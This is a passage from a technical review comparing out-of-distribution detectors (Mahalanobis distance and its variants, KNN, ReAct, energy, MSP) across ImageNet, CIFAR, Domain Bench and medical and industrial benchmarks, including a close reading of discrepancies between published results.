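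Fine-tuning can also eliminate the advantage of relative Mahalanobis distance. Ren and colleagues tested a pretrained vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, again on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance got an AUROC of 67.2% and the relative version got 79.9%. After they fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-100, the ordinary version reached 94.4% and the relative version 93.1%. They suggest that fine-tuning had removed the features that don't help separate the classes. Losing these features helps when the OOD images come from a similar dataset, but a detector might need them to recognise an image from another domain.

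*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) addresses a different problem, the length of the feature vectors. Müller and Hein tested whether the features of each class are Gaussian and whether all classes share a covariance matrix. In several ImageNet networks, neither was true. In SwinV2-B, a transformer, the lengths varied far more within and between classes than they would if the features were Gaussian, and longer vectors consistently got higher OOD scores, whether the image was ID or OOD. OOD images with short vectors were therefore mistaken for ID images, including plain black or single-colour pictures, which produce little activity in a network.

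Mahalanobis++ corrects Mahalanobis distance by dividing every feature vector by its length, as KNN does, before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the score. For SwinV2-B, this cut the mismatch between the classes' covariance matrices from 0.26 to 0.12 on Müller and Hein's measure, where zero means the matrices are identical. Müller and Hein also ran 17 simple tests with synthetic images, such as noise and flat colours, and counted a miss rate of 10% or more as a failure. With SwinV2, ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed ten tests and Mahalanobis++ failed none.

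Dividing features by their length made results slightly worse for one ViT, whose feature lengths were already well-behaved after training with a carefully chosen mix of image augmentation and weight regularization. The division, which KNN also uses, discards length, so an OOD image whose features point in a familiar direction will be mistaken for in-distribution, however unusual their length.

### ReAct

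ReAct, short for "rectified activations", leaves the distances alone and changes the input to the final layer. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, replace every feature above a cap $c$ with $c$, compute the logits from the capped features, and by default use the energy score:

$$\bar z_i = \min(z_i, c) \qquad\qquad \bar\ell = W\bar z + b \qquad\qquad S_{\text{ReAct}} = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{\bar\ell_j}$$

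Consider a classifier with two features, two classes with weights (1, 1) and (−1, 0.5), and no constants $b$. An ID image has features (1, 0.9), and an OOD image has (0.5, 6), with one feature far above the usual range. With a cap of 1, the results are:

| Image | Features | Logits | Log-sum-exp | Largest probability |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| ID, before and after | (1, 0.9) | 1.9 and −0.55 | 1.98 | 92.1% |
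| OOD, before | (0.5, 6) | 6.5 and 2.5 | 6.52 | 98.2% |
| OOD, after | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 and 0 | 1.70 | 81.8% |

Before capping, both baselines score the OOD image as more familiar than the ID image. Capping changes only the OOD image's scores, and the ID image then correctly scores as more familiar.

ReAct depends on a pattern that Sun and colleagues observed in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On ID images, all the features had nearly the same average value. On OOD images, the averages varied much more, and a few were very high. Part of the cause may be batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales internal values using averages from the training images. Those averages don't fit OOD images, and the pattern vanished when Sun and colleagues recomputed them on a batch of OOD images. Networks with other kinds of normalisation showed similar patterns, so batch normalisation can't be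 the whole explanation.

Sun and colleagues also argue mathematically that capping lowers the average of OOD features more than that of ID features if the OOD features have a wider spread and a longer upper tail. To extend this to the logits, they assume that each class's weights add up to a positive number. They note that adding a constant to all the weights achieves this without changing the class probabilities. But it does change the energy score, because every logit increases by the constant times the sum of the features, so the assumption is a real restriction when ReAct uses energy. The second class in the example violates the assumption, and ReAct still works there, as it did in their experiments without adding the constant.

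Sun and colleagues set the cap so that 90% of the feature values from ID images fall below it, which gave $c = 1$ on ImageNet. They chose that percentile using images of random noise, so they needed no real OOD photographs. The average miss rate was 58.4% with no cap, 44.6% with the cap at the 99th percentile and 31.4% at the 90th. It rose to 74.6% at the 65th, where the cap destroys too much of the information in the ID images' features. Capping takes almost no time. It lowered classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but developers can avoid this loss by using the uncapped features to classify any image that ReAct accepts.

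ReAct should fail on OOD images without unusually large features, since the cap leaves their features unchanged. It can also fail when too many features are large. For example, if an OOD image has features (3, 3), capping reduces them to (1, 1), but the image's log-sum-exp of 2.08 is still higher than the ID image's 1.98.

### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

The early papers each reported an improvement over existing detectors, using networks trained on varied photographs. In the KNN experiments with CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, Sun and colleagues measured average miss rates of 57.7% for MSP, 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 29.2% for KNN. Mahalanobis distance did better than KNN on three of the five OOD sets, including SVHN, where it missed 9.2% of the images and KNN missed 28.0%. Its average was worse because it missed most of the images in two sets of scenes.

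Mahalanobis distance did very badly on ImageNet. In the ReAct experiments with a ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues reported that it had a miss rate of 87.4% and an AUROC of 55.5%, barely above chance. ReAct had a miss rate of 31.4% and an AUROC of 93.0%. The KNN paper reports a miss rate of 54.7% for KNN on the same four OOD sets. It repeats the ReAct paper's Mahalanobis figures to the second decimal, so the two papers provide only one measurement of that method.

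Both papers attribute the weak results of Mahalanobis distance to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which they say make the Gaussian assumption less plausible. The number of classes can't be the full explanation, because in the ReAct experiments the results also depended on the network. With ResNet-50, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 85.0% on Textures and 42.4% on SUN, a set of scenes. With MobileNet, a smaller network trained on the same classes, it had 33.1% on Textures and 86.3% on SUN.

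Recent comparisons contradict the ImageNet ranking. The table compares the AUROC figures from the ReAct and KNN papers with those Krumpl and colleagues reported in 2026. It also includes ViM and NCI. ViM measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features and uses that amount as the logit for an extra class. NCI combines the length of a feature vector with how well it lines up with the final layer's class weights.

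| Detector | ImageNet, 2021–22 | ImageNet, 2026 | CIFAR-10, 2026 | CIFAR-100, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 82.0% | 77.9% | 88.0% | 78.6% |
| Energy | 86.2% | 41.7% | 87.5% | 81.0% |
| ReAct | 93.0% | 69.7% | 86.7% | 81.4% |
| KNN | 84.4% | 85.6% | 91.5% | 80.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.5% | 89.8% | 88.7% | 63.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | – | 88.6% | 90.4% | 80.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | – | 89.9% | 91.1% | 80.5% |
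| ViM | – | 85.5% | 91.7% | 78.4% |
| NCI | – | 84.6% | 89.1% | 81.2% |

Both ImageNet columns use a ResNet-50, but the OOD sets differ, and the networks' weights probably do too. The Mahalanobis rows may also come from different detectors. According to the ReAct paper, its Mahalanobis detector required training a separate classifier, as the original multi-layer detector does. Krumpl and colleagues also tested that multi-layer detector and got an AUROC of 54.4% on ImageNet, very close to the old figure. The extra layers may therefore have caused much of the early failure.

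How a network was trained can also reverse the ranking of detectors. Müller and Hein compared detectors on 44 ImageNet networks, using the same five OOD sets for each. Two of the networks were ResNet-50s. On the one with higher classification accuracy, ReAct missed 99.4% of OOD images and Mahalanobis distance missed 49.5%. The other was trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. On that network, ReAct missed 42.1% and Mahalanobis distance missed 95.5%. Mahalanobis++ varied much less, missing 52.0% on the first network and 44.5% on the second.

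Averaged over all 44 networks, the miss rates were 34.9% for Mahalanobis++, 41.8% for relative Mahalanobis distance, 41.9% for ViM, 42.5% for ordinary Mahalanobis distance, 48.9% for KNN, 51.0% for ReAct, 52.7% for MSP and 53.0% for energy. ReAct's cap lowered energy's miss rate by only two percentage points, compared with 27 in the original ImageNet experiment, and in some transformers it made detection worse. On the six networks of a popular size, ViT-B/16, ordinary Mahalanobis distance beat KNN on three and lost on the other three, while Mahalanobis++ beat KNN on all six.

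Mahalanobis++ is the best default among these detectors for a large network trained on ImageNet, but its lead is less certain on smaller datasets. In Krumpl and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, ReAct, NCI, energy, KNN and both modified Mahalanobis detectors are within one point of one another. Müller and Hein tested eight networks on CIFAR-100 and found average miss rates of 44.1% for Mahalanobis++, 50.9% for KNN and 52.5% for ordinary Mahalanobis distance. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of detector in their tests, as Mahalanobis++ missed 18.6% of OOD images with a small pretrained ViT and 72.9% with a ResNet-18.

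Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores, not including KNN, on networks trained on CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. In a conventional network trained from scratch, energy and the largest logit did best on OOD sets that resembled the training images, while scores based on the geometry of the features did better on more distant sets. In fine-tuned ViTs, the best scores included ViM and others that measure the part of an image's features outside the main directions of the training features. Mahalanobis++ beat ordinary Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on the conventional network and 61% on the ViT, but it rarely ranked among the best scores. On ImageNet, however, Mahalanobis++ was the best score in 34% of cases, more than any other, while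 the ordinary version was best in 6%.

*One Model, Many Behaviors*, a related 2026 paper also by Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, applied 21 detectors to 56 ImageNet ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report its main result, that no detector was best for all 56 networks. Some training methods that raised classification accuracy, such as blending two training pictures into one, also slightly lowered average detection performance. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger warn that the detectors' default settings usually suit a standard training method, which can bias comparisons on networks trained differently.

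Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which detectors would suit a trained network by measuring how tightly its training features cluster by class and how well the clusters align with the final layer's weights. They used these measurements to shortlist about eight detectors for each network, without any OOD images. The predictions transferred well from one conventional network to another, but on 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned ViTs, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well. The developers of a colon classifier would still have to test several detectors on their own network, with both withheld tissue and foreign images.

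## How the detectors perform on eleven single-domain datasets

On Domain Bench, detectors that measure distances between feature vectors caught foreign images much better than those that use the logits. No detector was reliably good at catching withheld classes. All the results below are for detectors without a domain filter in front of them.

### Average results

In 2025, Yang and colleagues trained three networks on each dataset: a ResNet-50 fine-tuned from ImageNet weights, a small fine-tuned DINOv2, and a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with supervised contrastive learning. The table gives the average FPR@95 over ten datasets, excluding Rock. Each cell lists the result for withheld classes first and foreign images second. Lower is better, and random scoring gives 95%.

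| Detector | Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Contrastive ResNet-50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis | 59.9 / 16.2 | 62.5 / 18.5 | 62.3 / 34.7 |
| KNN | 64.4 / 25.8 | 61.9 / 25.4 | 61.5 / 32.9 |
| MSP | 61.8 / 38.9 | 65.4 / 43.0 | – |
| Energy | 65.3 / 41.4 | 65.0 / 37.3 | – |
| NCI | 74.5 / 36.1 | 66.7 / 35.3 | – |
| ReAct | 71.9 / 47.7 | 64.2 / 36.4 | – |

The contrastive network has no final layer to compute logits, so only KNN and Mahalanobis distance work with it. For comparison, KNN on a frozen DINOv2 scored 79.7% on withheld classes and 0.9% on foreign images.

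Where the per-dataset figures are complete, their simple means differ from the published averages by up to 1.5 percentage points, perhaps because some datasets contributed more runs than others. These differences are too small to affect the main pattern.

Yang and colleagues describe the results on foreign images as a catastrophic failure. This is fair for the rules that use logits, because a person would never confuse a handwritten digit with a satellite tile, and the frozen network almost never does. It overstates the problem for Mahalanobis distance, which had an AUROC of 94.4% on foreign images with the fine-tuned ResNet-50. Every detector did worse on withheld classes than on foreign images on average. The best score on withheld classes, 59.9%, is worse than the worst score on foreign images, 47.7%.

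The averages also don't show that single-domain training caused the errors. With the fine-tuned ResNet-50, the AUROC on foreign images was 87.4% for MSP, 87.6% for energy, 84.9% for ReAct and 91.1% for KNN. All four are within two points of the CIFAR-10 figures from Krumpl and colleagues' 2026 comparison, although CIFAR-10 is a multi-domain dataset. The comparison is loose because the networks and OOD sets differ. Domain Bench doesn't include a proper control, which would be a multi-domain classifier trained in the same way and tested on the same foreign images.

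The detectors rank differently here than in some ImageNet results. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 86.7% for ReAct and 82.5% for KNN on an ImageNet ResNet-50. On Domain Bench's foreign images, KNN is ahead of ReAct by six points. Even on ImageNet, KNN beat ReAct on pictures of textures, 97.3% to 91.9%, so the choice of OOD images probably accounts for some of the difference.

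On the fine-tuned ResNet-50, ReAct's cap made detection worse on average than plain energy, raising FPR@95 by 6.6 points on withheld classes and 6.3 on foreign images. On the fine-tuned DINOv2, the cap made less than one point of difference.

### Results by dataset

The ranking of detectors depends heavily on the dataset, especially for withheld classes. The next table shows eight datasets, again with withheld classes first and foreign images second. The first four columns are for the fine-tuned ResNet-50.

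| Dataset | Mahalanobis | KNN | MSP | ReAct | Frozen DINOv2, KNN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Colon | 40.8 / 12.5 | 40.0 / 13.2 | 59.1 / 53.0 | 39.0 / 61.2 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Tissue | 91.4 / 3.8 | 92.6 / 31.6 | 84.2 / 76.6 | 81.7 / 48.0 | 89.3 / 0.0 |
| EuroSAT | 51.4 / 13.7 | 48.4 / 31.3 | 41.3 / 49.8 | 55.5 / 54.4 | 69.1 / 0.3 |
| Fashion | 75.8 / 6.3 | 79.0 / 14.9 | 75.6 / 19.7 | 82.0 / 37.4 | 65.6 / 1.8 |
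| Food | 76.8 / 52.1 | 73.3 / 62.7 | 74.9 / 63.7 | 85.9 / 71.1 | 80.0 / 0.6 |
| Garbage | 59.8 / 13.9 | 77.9 / 33.3 | 68.0 / 42.0 | 82.9 / 58.6 | 87.2 / 0.4 |
| Rock | 83.1 / 44.2 | 77.3 / 61.8 | 85.8 / 71.8 | 84.7 / 75.0 | 91.9 / 6.6 |
| Yoga | 72.3 / 36.9 | 83.3 / 33.7 | 77.1 / 36.9 | 75.8 / 39.2 | 83.7 / 1.7 |

On the ResNet-50, each of the four detectors has the best score for withheld classes on two datasets. ReAct has the second-worst average for withheld classes but is best on Colon and Tissue, the two microscope datasets. For foreign images, Mahalanobis distance is best on seven of the eight datasets, and KNN is best on the other, Yoga.

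A detector can be good at one task and nearly useless at the other. On Tissue, Mahalanobis distance caught foreign images with few false alarms, but its false-alarm rate on unknown kidney tissue was 91.4%, barely better than random scoring. On Colon, ReAct did better on withheld tissue (39.0%) than on foreign images (61.2%).

On Butterfly, Cards and Plant, Mahalanobis distance had the highest AUROC of the same four detectors for both kinds of OOD image. On Plant, its AUROC was 96.0% for withheld leaf classes and 99.8% for foreign images. With the right detector, a classifier trained on a narrow subject can therefore be very good at identifying foreign images.

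Withheld classes may be hard to detect partly because some classifiers haven't learned the known classes well. In 2026, Yang and colleagues reported the best test accuracy of their fine-tuned ResNet-50 on each dataset. It was 99.7% on Colon and 99.3% on EuroSAT, where withheld classes were easiest to detect, but 78.9% on Tissue, 66.5% on Rock and 52.9% on Food. High accuracy doesn't guarantee good detection, though. The Fashion classifier was 98.4% accurate, and the detectors still did badly on withheld clothing.

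### Which foreign images get through

These are the FPR@95 figures for the fine-tuned ResNet-50 colon classifier on each foreign set:

| Foreign set | MSP | Energy | ReAct | KNN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chest X-rays | 3.3 | 3.1 | 41.0 | 12.4 | 16.7 |
| Places365 | 36.9 | 75.5 | 52.4 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| MNIST | 38.2 | 41.1 | 45.7 | 26.7 | 27.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.8 | 89.1 | 62.6 | 11.9 | 8.7 |
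| SVHN | 63.5 | 77.4 | 77.2 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.9 | 92.1 | 64.2 | 11.6 | 9.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72.4 | 89.3 | 72.3 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Textures | 96.1 | 98.5 | 74.2 | 17.8 | 13.2 |

The 53% in the abstract by Yang and colleagues is the MSP average. Every detector in the table does better than that figure on MNIST, but the three that use logits all do much worse than that figure on textures.

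MSP and energy are the best detectors for X-rays, but both do worse than KNN and Mahalanobis distance on the other seven sets, and energy is the worst of the five detectors on six of those. A pathology laboratory that expected its stray images to be X-rays would miss the two best detectors if it chose by the average over all eight sets. ReAct's cap is especially harmful on X-rays, where it raises energy's FPR@95 from 3.1% to 41.0%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the cap lowers energy's FPR@95 from 89.1% to 62.6%.

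The performance of KNN and Mahalanobis distance varies much less, but both do worst on handwritten digits, so an image that looks strange to a person isn't reliably far from the training data in the classifier's feature space.

### Frozen, fine-tuned and contrastive networks

Comparing DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning isolates the effect of fine-tuning better than the earlier comparison with ResNet-50, because the architecture, starting weights and KNN rule stay the same. Fine-tuning moderately improved detection of withheld classes, lowering average FPR@95 from 79.7% to 61.9%, but made detection of images from other domains much worse, raising average FPR@95 from 0.9% to 25.4%.

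The damage from fine-tuning varied widely. On Colon, it lowered the score for withheld tissue from 67.4% to 31.2% (lower is better) and raised the score for foreign images only from 0.0% to 1.6%. Mahalanobis distance on the same fine-tuned network scored 37.6% on withheld tissue and 0.3% on foreign images. A fine-tuned DINOv2 is therefore the best single network for the colon task, and it leaves little room for improvement on foreign images.

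Fine-tuning harmed detection much more on photographs. KNN's score on foreign images rose from less than 2% to 48.4% for Food, 48.7% for Butterfly and 51.2% for Yoga. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the purest single-domain datasets should suffer most, since microscope slides are much more uniform than web photographs of yoga. One possible reason is that most of the foreign sets contain everyday photographs, which resemble pictures of food or people more than slides.

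The frozen network did poorly on withheld classes on average, but there were also exceptions. It was close to chance on new butterfly species and playing cards, with AUROCs of 53.0% and 52.8%. But on withheld clothing in Fashion, its FPR@95 of 65.6% was lower than that of any detector on the fine-tuned ResNet-50. On Tissue, KNN did slightly better with frozen DINOv2 features than with fine-tuned ResNet-50 features. Training on the known classes doesn't always produce features that separate them from unknown ones.

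Yang and colleagues also ran Mahalanobis distance on the frozen DINOv2 in 2026. It averaged 1.1% on foreign images and 81.2% on withheld classes, much like KNN. On Colon, however, it flagged 100% of the known tissue in all five draws when set to catch 95% of the withheld tissue. They explain that the features retain no information about tissue type, but that can't be right, because such features would give an AUROC of about 50%. The AUROC here was 28.6%, which means the detector usually scored withheld tissue as more familiar than known tissue. KNN had an AUROC of 73.0% on the same task with frozen DINOv2 features, so the features did contain the information and the problem was in how the Mahalanobis score used it. An exact 100% in every draw could also point to a fault in the run.

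Supervised contrastive training made KNN slightly better at detecting withheld classes and somewhat worse at detecting foreign images, compared with the fine-tuned ResNet-50. Withheld-class detection improved most on Fashion, from 79.0% to 59.6%, and on EuroSAT, from 48.4% to 34.1%. The contrastive network also started without ImageNet weights and trained on pictures with randomly altered or removed colours. Either difference could have made foreign images harder to detect, so the results don't isolate the effect of the contrastive method.

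### Variation between draws

The supplement to Yang and colleagues' 2026 paper gives the standard deviation across the five draws of withheld classes, and many are large. On Yoga, Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR@95 of 30.2% on foreign images, with a standard deviation of 24.9 points. Four draws at 19% and one at 75%, for example, would give almost exactly this average and standard deviation. A developer with a yoga classifier could therefore get a detector that performs much better or much worse than average.

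This variation is surprising because every draw uses the same foreign images. Only the known classes change, and the network is retrained on them. Some of the variation may therefore come from chance in training rather than from the choice of classes. Separating the two would require several training runs for each draw.

The number of classes seems to affect how much the results vary between draws. Food has 101 classes, so each draw withholds a broad sample, and the standard deviation for Mahalanobis distance on foreign images was only 2.6 points. Yoga has six classes, and each draw withholds two. Colon has nine, and Mahalanobis distance scored 12.7% on foreign images with a standard deviation of 14.2 points.

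Results varied most on the withheld tissue in Colon. MSP averaged 59.1% with a standard deviation of 36.1 points, so it must have detected the withheld tissue easily in some draws and hardly at all in others. ReAct, KNN and Mahalanobis distance had nearly identical averages, between 39.0% and 40.6%, with standard deviations of 12.1, 23.4 and 12.9 points, so ReAct's first place means very little. KNN is riskier than its average suggests because it did much worse on some tissue types than on others.

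With five draws, the standard error of an average is a little under half the standard deviation across draws, or about 11 points for Mahalanobis distance on Yoga. The eight detectors tested on Yoga in 2026 all averaged between 26.8% and 35.7% on foreign images, so there is no meaningful ranking on that dataset. The detectors faced the same draws, so one could still have beaten another consistently even if both varied widely. The supplement gives only averages and standard deviations, not the results for each draw that would be needed to check this.

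### Where the two papers disagree

Many of the 2026 results probably come from the same trained networks as the 2025 results. On Colon, for instance, the energy detector scored 61.0% and 70.7% with the fine-tuned ResNet-50 in 2025, and 60.96% and 70.74% in 2026. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to agree this closely. The 2026 paper therefore adds the standard deviations and some new detectors, but little independent confirmation of the 2025 results.

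The Food results agree just as closely, even though the two papers list different image widths. MSP scored 74.9% and 63.7% in the 2025 paper, which lists 64 pixels, and 74.86% and 63.69% in the 2026 paper, which lists 224. The classifiers were probably the same, so one of the widths is probably wrong. The low accuracy on Food would make more sense with the smaller images.

Some baselines did change. On Garbage, ReAct's FPR@95 on foreign images with the fine-tuned ResNet-50 fell from 58.6% to 36.0%. On EuroSAT, the MSP score for withheld classes with the fine-tuned DINOv2 rose from 57.8% to 75.5%. New training runs could explain both changes, because results vary so much between draws.

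The disagreement over Mahalanobis distance with supervised contrastive features is much harder to explain. This table again lists withheld classes first and foreign images second.

| Dataset | KNN, 2025 | KNN, 2026 | Mahalanobis, 2025 | Mahalanobis, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Colon | 28.1 / 21.8 | 28.1 / 22.0 | 38.5 / 57.1 | 68.9 / 4.1 |
| Tissue | 90.2 / 61.8 | 87.6 / 54.1 | 94.6 / 64.4 | 86.2 / 0.02 |
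| EuroSAT | 34.1 / 20.6 | 34.1 / 20.7 | 26.1 / 17.5 | 72.8 / 14.0 |
| Fashion | 59.6 / 23.2 | 58.8 / 23.2 | 69.1 / 38.8 | 76.5 / 6.6 |
| Food | 65.7 / 44.0 | 65.8 / 44.1 | 73.0 / 49.6 | 95.2 / 89.9 |
| Garbage | 84.6 / 70.2 | 84.7 / 70.7 | 77.2 / 45.6 | 90.1 / 6.1 |
| Rock | 88.3 / 84.0 | 87.1 / 84.0 | 97.0 / 72.1 | 84.9 / 72.0 |
| Yoga | 70.9 / 36.1 | 71.5 / 36.3 | 69.2 / 34.2 | 74.4 / 75.1 |

KNN's results agree to within 1.3 points on every dataset except Tissue, so the networks were probably the same for most datasets. If so, the Mahalanobis detector must have changed. It became far better at detecting foreign images on four datasets, far worse on Food and Yoga, and worse at detecting withheld classes on six of the eight.

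Neither paper explains the change. One possible cause is that the feature vectors were divided by their length in an earlier step in only one of the papers. This wouldn't affect KNN, which does the same division itself, but it could greatly change the results for Mahalanobis distance. The covariance matrix may also have been adjusted differently, but that would probably have changed the results for the fine-tuned ResNet-50 too, and on Colon those are almost the same in both papers.

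The discrepancy reverses the result for contrastive training on Colon. In the 2025 figures, contrastive training made Mahalanobis distance much worse at detecting foreign images (57.1%, compared with 12.5% for the fine-tuned ResNet-50). In the 2026 figures, it helped (4.1% compared with 12.7%). Yang and colleagues conclude in 2026 that contrastive training does not reliably solve the problem, because its average is worse. But that average depends on very poor results for Food, Rock and Yoga. Contrastive training was better on Colon, Tissue and Garbage, and about equal on EuroSAT and Fashion.

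The 2026 Mahalanobis average for the fine-tuned ResNet-50 is also inconsistent. The main results give 25.6% on foreign images, but the eight per-dataset figures in the supplement average 22.5%. For KNN, both give 35.0%. The Mahalanobis discrepancy matters because Yang and colleagues use the higher figure as the baseline for their new training method.

To reproduce these results, someone would thus need to know more than the name "Mahalanobis distance", including which layer supplied the features, whether the detector divided them by their length, and how it estimated and adjusted the covariance matrix. They would also need the training settings, but the 2025 paper gives two learning rates for DINOv2 that differ by a factor of ten. The group included code with the 2025 paper's supplementary material and says it will release the 2026 code, weights and data splits once a venue accepts the paper.

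### Choosing a detector

For foreign images, a developer with an ordinary fine-tuned classifier should try Mahalanobis distance first. It had the best average on both fine-tuned networks and beat MSP by more than 20 points on each. ViM is also worth trying, as its 2026 average on the fine-tuned ResNet-50 was within a point of Mahalanobis distance's. Both need testing before use, because even Mahalanobis distance scored 52.1% on Food. A frozen DINOv2 was far more dependable, with an FPR@95 below 3% on every dataset except Rock.

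For unknown classes, the averages barely help in choosing a detector. With the fine-tuned ResNet-50, Mahalanobis distance beats MSP by only 1.9 points on average, and differences between datasets and between draws are many times larger. The choice of network may matter more. On Colon, KNN scored 40.0% with the fine-tuned ResNet-50, 31.2% with the fine-tuned DINOv2 and 28.1% with the contrastive ResNet-50.

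Any detector will probably miss many images from unknown classes if its false-alarm rate is kept tolerable. To catch 95% of those images, the best detector on the fine-tuned ResNet-50 would wrongly flag about 60% of legitimate images on average. A hospital might accept false alarms on 5% of its slides, but neither paper reports what share of unknown tissue a detector would catch at that rate, so the hospital would have to measure this itself.

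The developers of a colon classifier could test a detector on unfamiliar tissue by withholding each of the nine tissue types from training in turn, which would take nine training runs. Separate results for each type would be more useful than one average, because a detector that usually works may still miss tumour cells. For foreign images, they should test the kinds of picture their system might receive, such as X-rays and other stained tissue, and give those results more weight than results on CIFAR photographs.

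## Whether medical, industrial and satellite benchmarks show the same pattern

Medical and industrial tests by other groups largely confirm Domain Bench's finding that feature distances detect foreign images better than logits do. In most of these tests, unknown classes were also harder to detect than foreign images, but in a benchmark of surgical videos they were easier.

### How foreign the test images are

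In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a classifier on each of three medical datasets and ran 24 post-hoc detectors on each classifier. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 22 detectors on pictures of small objects falling through a prototype industrial sorting machine. Their dataset has 3.1 million images in 444 classes, all taken with the same camera against the same blue background. They trained a ResNet-18 and a small transformer from scratch on four tasks, ranging from seven almond-related classes to 324 kinds of food.

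| Test | Known images | Nearer OOD images | More distant OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG | Cells from one type of tumour on stained slides | Cells from other tumours, in people and dogs | Cervical and breast cells with other stains |
| PhaKIR | Instruments in gallbladder operations | Other instruments, in gallbladder, bowel and pig kidney operations | Bowel polyps and eye operations |
| OASIS-3 | MRI scans of healthy brains and brains with Alzheimer's disease | Brains with strokes or tumours, and CT brain scans | MRI scans of the heart and abdomen |
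| ICONIC-444 | Selected foods on the sorting machine | Other foods on the same machine | Non-food items on the same machine, and ordinary photographs |

ICONIC-444 includes photographs from ImageNet, Places365 and two similar collections. Only these are about as far from the training images as a digit is from a colon slide. The non-food items in ICONIC-444, such as glass and stones, count as in-domain OOD if the domain is everything photographed by the same machine. The medical sets are also fairly close to their training images. Cervical cells and tumour cells are both stained and viewed under a microscope, and the heart scans come from the same type of scanner as the brain scans.

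According to Gutbrod and colleagues, an older benchmark, *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao and colleagues, 2020), tested 16 detectors on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides, and included unrelated images such as cat pictures among the inputs to reject. Gutbrod and colleagues object that natural images have limited relevance in medicine. The objection is fair if the aim is to imitate likely mistakes, but without such images their own benchmark can't show whether a detector would miss an input as obviously unrelated as a cat picture.

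Some of the medical OOD images belong to classes the classifier was trained on. The MIDOG classifier sorts cells into dividing cells, lookalikes and everything else, and a dividing cell from a dog's tumour still belongs to the first class. The CT scans in OASIS-3 show the same people as the MRI scans, so the classifier's two diagnoses still apply. Gutbrod and colleagues count these images as OOD because they expect the classifier to be unreliable on them, but under the label-based definition, a detector is correct to accept them.

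### Feature distances against logits

The table shows AUROC for the nearer OOD sets first, then for the more distant ones. For ICONIC-444, the first figure is for other foods and the second is for photographs, each averaged over all four tasks and both networks.

| Detector | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | ICONIC-444 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis | 63.2 / 90.9 | 76.5 / 51.5 | 96.2 / 100.0 | 82.3 / 92.2 |
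| KNN | 61.6 / 90.2 | 55.4 / 37.8 | 97.7 / 100.0 | 84.3 / 96.3 |
| ViM | 62.7 / 84.8 | 81.1 / 55.3 | 98.4 / 100.0 | 85.5 / 97.1 |
| ReAct | 57.4 / 84.9 | 48.4 / 25.9 | 70.2 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 82.0 |
| Energy | 56.9 / 84.5 | 40.2 / 34.3 | 49.4 / 69.7 | 77.6 / 69.3 |
| MSP | 55.9 / 80.9 | 50.2 / 32.5 | 53.5 / 78.5 | 79.9 / 81.0 |

Mahalanobis distance and KNN beat ReAct, energy and MSP in all eight comparisons. This supports feature distances more strongly than the results from Domain Bench, where their advantage was clear only for foreign images.

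The medical ranking differs sharply from the one Gutbrod and colleagues give for ImageNet. By average AUROC on the nearer OOD sets, Mahalanobis distance was 22nd of 24 detectors on ImageNet and 4th on the medical benchmarks. KNN rose from 20th to 5th, while ReAct fell from 4th to 11th. SCALE, which rescales features where ReAct caps them, fell from 1st to 10th. A developer who picked a detector from the ImageNet ranking would probably choose badly for a medical classifier. But the contrast may be partly due to the particular ImageNet network used, since Mahalanobis distance has been among the best detectors on others.

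Both groups suggest that specialised images produce tidier features because they vary less. Gutbrod and colleagues measured an average spread of pixel brightness of about 0.15 for MIDOG and PhaKIR, compared with 0.226 for ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues report nearly the same difference between ICONIC-444 and ImageNet. They also found that ICONIC-444's classes were much better separated, with a ratio of between-class to within-class distance of 3.67, compared with 1.31 for ImageNet. However, they used a ResNet-18 for ICONIC-444 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, so the networks may account for some of the difference in the ratio. Low variation isn't enough to make distance-based detection work. PhaKIR varies as little as MIDOG, but KNN did worse than chance on its more distant out-of-distribution sets.

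The number of classes may also matter. On the task with 324 foods, ReAct and similar methods began to outperform KNN, Mahalanobis distance and ViM, even though the images came from the same machine. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that ReAct-type methods suit tasks with many classes because their developers designed them on datasets like ImageNet. But having many classes doesn't always favor ReAct, since Mahalanobis distance still beat it on foreign images for Domain Bench's 101-class food dataset.

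ReAct's cap did better here than on Domain Bench's fine-tuned ResNet-50, where it hurt detection on average. It lowered the energy score's miss rate from 55.5% to 49.0% on ICONIC-444 photographs and raised AUROC from 49.4% to 70.2% on the nearer OASIS-3 sets. It made almost no difference on MIDOG and lowered AUROC on the more distant PhaKIR sets. Krumpl and colleagues used the non-food items as OOD images to look for the unusually high and uneven features that ReAct relies on. In the 324-food classifier, the ID and OOD features mostly overlapped, so the cap had little to correct. ReAct remained well behind KNN even where the cap helped.

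### Unknown classes against foreign images

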